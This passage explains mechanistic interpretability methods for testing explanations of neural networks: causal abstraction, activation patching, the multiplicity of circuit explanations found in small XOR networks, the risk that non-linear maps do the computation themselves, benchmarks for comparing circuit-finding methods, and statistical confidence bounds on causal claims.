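Causal abstraction turns this idea into a general test. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe it, the researcher first writes the proposed algorithm as a causal model with its own variables, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third". The researcher also specifies a map from the network's activations to those variables, then makes matching interventions on the algorithm and the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i in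 an agreed set,

τ(Run(network after i)) = Run(algorithm after ω(i))

where τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables and ω translates the intervention. In the example, ω turns "copy the unit's activation from the run on (4, 5, 6)" into "set the first sum to 9".

An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it has on another input. In a network, this is activation patching. Researchers usually test a sample of these interventions and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases where the patched network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

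A network can spread a variable across several units. Suppose one unit holds p + q and another holds p − q. If p is 3 and q is 1, the units hold 4 and 2. To set p to 5 without changing q, a researcher has to change the units to 6 and 4. Distributed alignment search, the method behind the disputed directions in GPT-2, learns this kind of conversion between units and variables.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The right answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers had previously found no groups of individual units that corresponded to this algorithm's variables, but they did find a correspondence after rotating the activations of a hidden layer.

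### Many explanations of one small network

An explanation that passes these tests may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute even this function in several ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

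The network was small enough for the researchers to test every circuit in it. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read every unit in a circuit as a logic gate without contradicting its activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of units that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

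Larger networks had more explanations. As hidden layer width rose from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had only one mapping.

These counts probably overstate the conflict. A circuit that can compute XOR on its own may not be the part the full network uses, and Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that also account for the rest of the network. Some mappings may be compatible, because a network can compute a value in one layer and pass it to the next. XOR is also a simple test, with only four possible inputs. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

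The problem also occurs beyond XOR. The researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept any explanation that lets them do so. An auditor may need more. If one explanation of a loan model includes a step that infers the applicant's sex and another doesn't, the auditor needs to know which is right.

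### When the map does the work

Rotations are a fairly simple way to translate activations into variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. They prove that a perfect map then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
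- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third conditions suggest how this is possible. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can itself compute what the algorithm would do with that input, then choose an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

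Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice by training reversible neural networks to serve as the map. On the task with two pairs of objects, where guessing gives 50%, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on a network with random weights. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm checks whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and chooses its answer accordingly. Under the trained maps, this algorithm matched untrained models almost perfectly, although those models can't do the task.

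In another experiment, each network was trained to use a particular algorithm, so the right answer was known. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)". With linear maps, the algorithm that a network had learned scored about 100% in the second layer, while the alternative scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

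Linear maps picked out the right algorithm both times, which is some evidence in their favour. However, the researchers had trained these networks to store the algorithm's variables in particular units, so a linear map was sufficient. Networks trained normally may store some variables non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those.

The most useful result for choosing between maps is in an appendix. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When the researchers tested with entirely new names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained model with 410 million parameters. On the trained model it still worked perfectly, and a linear map worked reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had apparently depended on the particular names, while the map for the trained model was more general.

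Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and even grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets a researcher control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. Suppose a child correctly compares pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child does this by judging sameness within each pair, they should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. An explanation that fits only the shapes and faces already tested can't support this prediction.

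Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used causal variables to predict whether language models would answer correctly. One method checked whether the model had formed the key variables, and another used the variables' values. On unfamiliar kinds of prompts, both methods predicted this better than methods that used internal features without regard to their causal role. The tasks included symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and following instructions.

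### What a located part predicts

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that tracing a fact to one place in a network does not reliably show where to edit it. In the adding network, for example, an engineer can raise the output by 10 by adding 10 to the first sum, the third number or the final total. A successful edit shows that the engineer can control the output from that place, but not that the network normally stores the relevant information there.

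A circuit for a task should also recur across examples and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani measured both properties for six tasks. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples.

| Parts that make up the circuit | Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost when disabling the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
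| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Neither kind of circuit is both stable and specific. In one model, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of those heads gave the start-of-text marker 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt. Such a head may be necessary for the right answer without doing anything specific to the question. Other researchers had treated overlapping circuits as evidence that two tasks share an algorithm, but that inference is weak because the circuits for addition and science questions also overlapped here.

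Addition was a partial exception. Disabling the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

The choice of attribution method also greatly affected which circuit was found. Li and Subramani compared integrated-gradients patching with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A researcher who uses only one method could easily mistake an effect of that method for a fact about the task.

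### Comparing methods on the same tasks

To compare methods fairly, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark with fixed models, prompts and corrupted inputs. Its four tasks are the completion of sentences like the one about Mary and John, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. One part of the benchmark tests how well methods find circuits. It measures a circuit's faithfulness as

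f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is a logit difference and "empty" means that every component has been disabled.

The benchmark combines faithfulness across circuits of many sizes in two ways, because researchers want circuits for different purposes. Suppose m is 0 for the empty circuit and 4 for the full model, and a circuit without the negative name movers reaches 5, so its faithfulness is 1.25. One measure scores this circuit higher for exceeding 1, because it is meant for finding the parts that help the model do the task. The other counts the extra 0.25 as an error, because it is meant for finding circuits that behave like the model, including the parts that make it worse at the task.

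Attribution methods, including attribution patching, were among the best at finding circuits, as were methods that learn which components to keep. The benchmark's other part tests whether methods can find a given variable inside a model. Distributed alignment search did best on this part, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. Combining several methods and removing components with unstable effects produced better circuits, and non-linear methods substantially improved the search for variables. The improvement from non-linear methods needs careful checking in light of Sutter and colleagues' results, because a more flexible map can score well by doing more of the computation itself. The benchmark offers some protection because its hidden test for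 sentences like the one about Mary and John uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit is the only good one. To address this, Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they can check which connections a method gets right. Nobody has a known circuit to check against for a model trained in the normal way.

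### A confidence bound for a causal claim

Another difficulty is that a result like "this circuit recovers 97% of the behaviour" comes from a limited number of tests. Researchers may also have checked the results as they came in and stopped at a convenient moment. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers state exactly which average they are claiming and attach a bound that allows for this. The claim takes the form

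θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

where D is a declared population of inputs, Π is a declared population of interventions, and Y is a score from 0 to 1 for each test. Y could be the recovery from a patch, or 1 whenever the network and the proposed algorithm disagree.

If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that the measured average is within

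√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of θ. With 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.03. This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking and stops when the result looks good, because every check is another chance to be misled by luck.

Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which hold at every check simultaneously. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points, which widens the margin after 2,000 tests to 0.07. A more efficient version places a series of hypothetical bets against each candidate value of θ and rejects the value if the bets would multiply the starting money by 20. This version rejects false values quickly when scores vary little, and in experiments on GPT-2 small its margin after 2,000 samples was about 0.005.

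Researchers can also oversample interventions that seem likely to reveal failures. The method then gives each of these tests less weight so that the average still reflects the declared population. Each test of an intervention sampled three times as often as Π specifies counts one third as much.

The result can depend on the declared population of activation swaps. Asiaee reduced a hidden layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to the 256 with the most variable activations. Each test copied activations from one image's run into another's, in both the original and the reduced network. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the networks agreed in 99% of tests, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. With a 50% chance, they agreed in only 69%. Both figures are correct because they measure agreement over different populations of swaps.

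The GPT-2 results show that a set of heads can have a high certified score without explaining the model's behavior. Restoring 13 heads from the Mary and John circuit recovered 97.2% of the model's preference for the right name on average, and restoring just three name movers recovered 96.4%. Both results were certified for at least 95% recovery. The three name movers copy a name, but that doesn't explain how the model works out which name to copy.

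Asiaee acknowledges this limit and describes the method as a way to estimate a causal quantity reliably, not to establish that a proposed explanation captures the network's causal structure. All 85 XOR circuits from Méloux and colleagues would pass a certification test based on their outputs. The maps for untrained Pythia models could also pass if the declared population contained only familiar names.

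### Predictions made before the test

To test whether patching has recovered an explanation, researchers need to fix the algorithm, the map and the list of components, then write down predictions for cases they have not tried. Wang and colleagues came close to this when they used their circuit to construct sentences that would make GPT-2 choose the wrong name. A stronger test would state the expected error rate in advance and include new names and sentence patterns.

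The predictions should also cover new interventions. A map fitted to patches of one variable at a time should predict the output when two variables change together, including any interaction between them. The replacement activations should come from realistic inputs, so that a failed prediction can be attributed to the explanation rather than to an unnatural state.

Editing the model's weights tests whether the explanation is specific. If certain heads detect repeated names, a researcher should be able to change their weights and predict which sentences the model will get wrong and which other abilities it will keep. Li and Subramani's results suggest that the second prediction will be harder, because many components that matter for one task also matter for the others.

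When several explanations fit the existing evidence, the best tests are those for which they predict different results, such as the patch from (4, 5, 9) in the adding network. If two explanations predict the same result for every test in the declared population, a researcher can use either one to predict and control the network within that population, but can't claim to know which computation the network performs.

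As a control, the researcher can fit a map to an untrained copy of the network in the same way and run the same tests on it. If the untrained copy also passes, the success came from the map, so the tests are not evidence of what the trained network learned.
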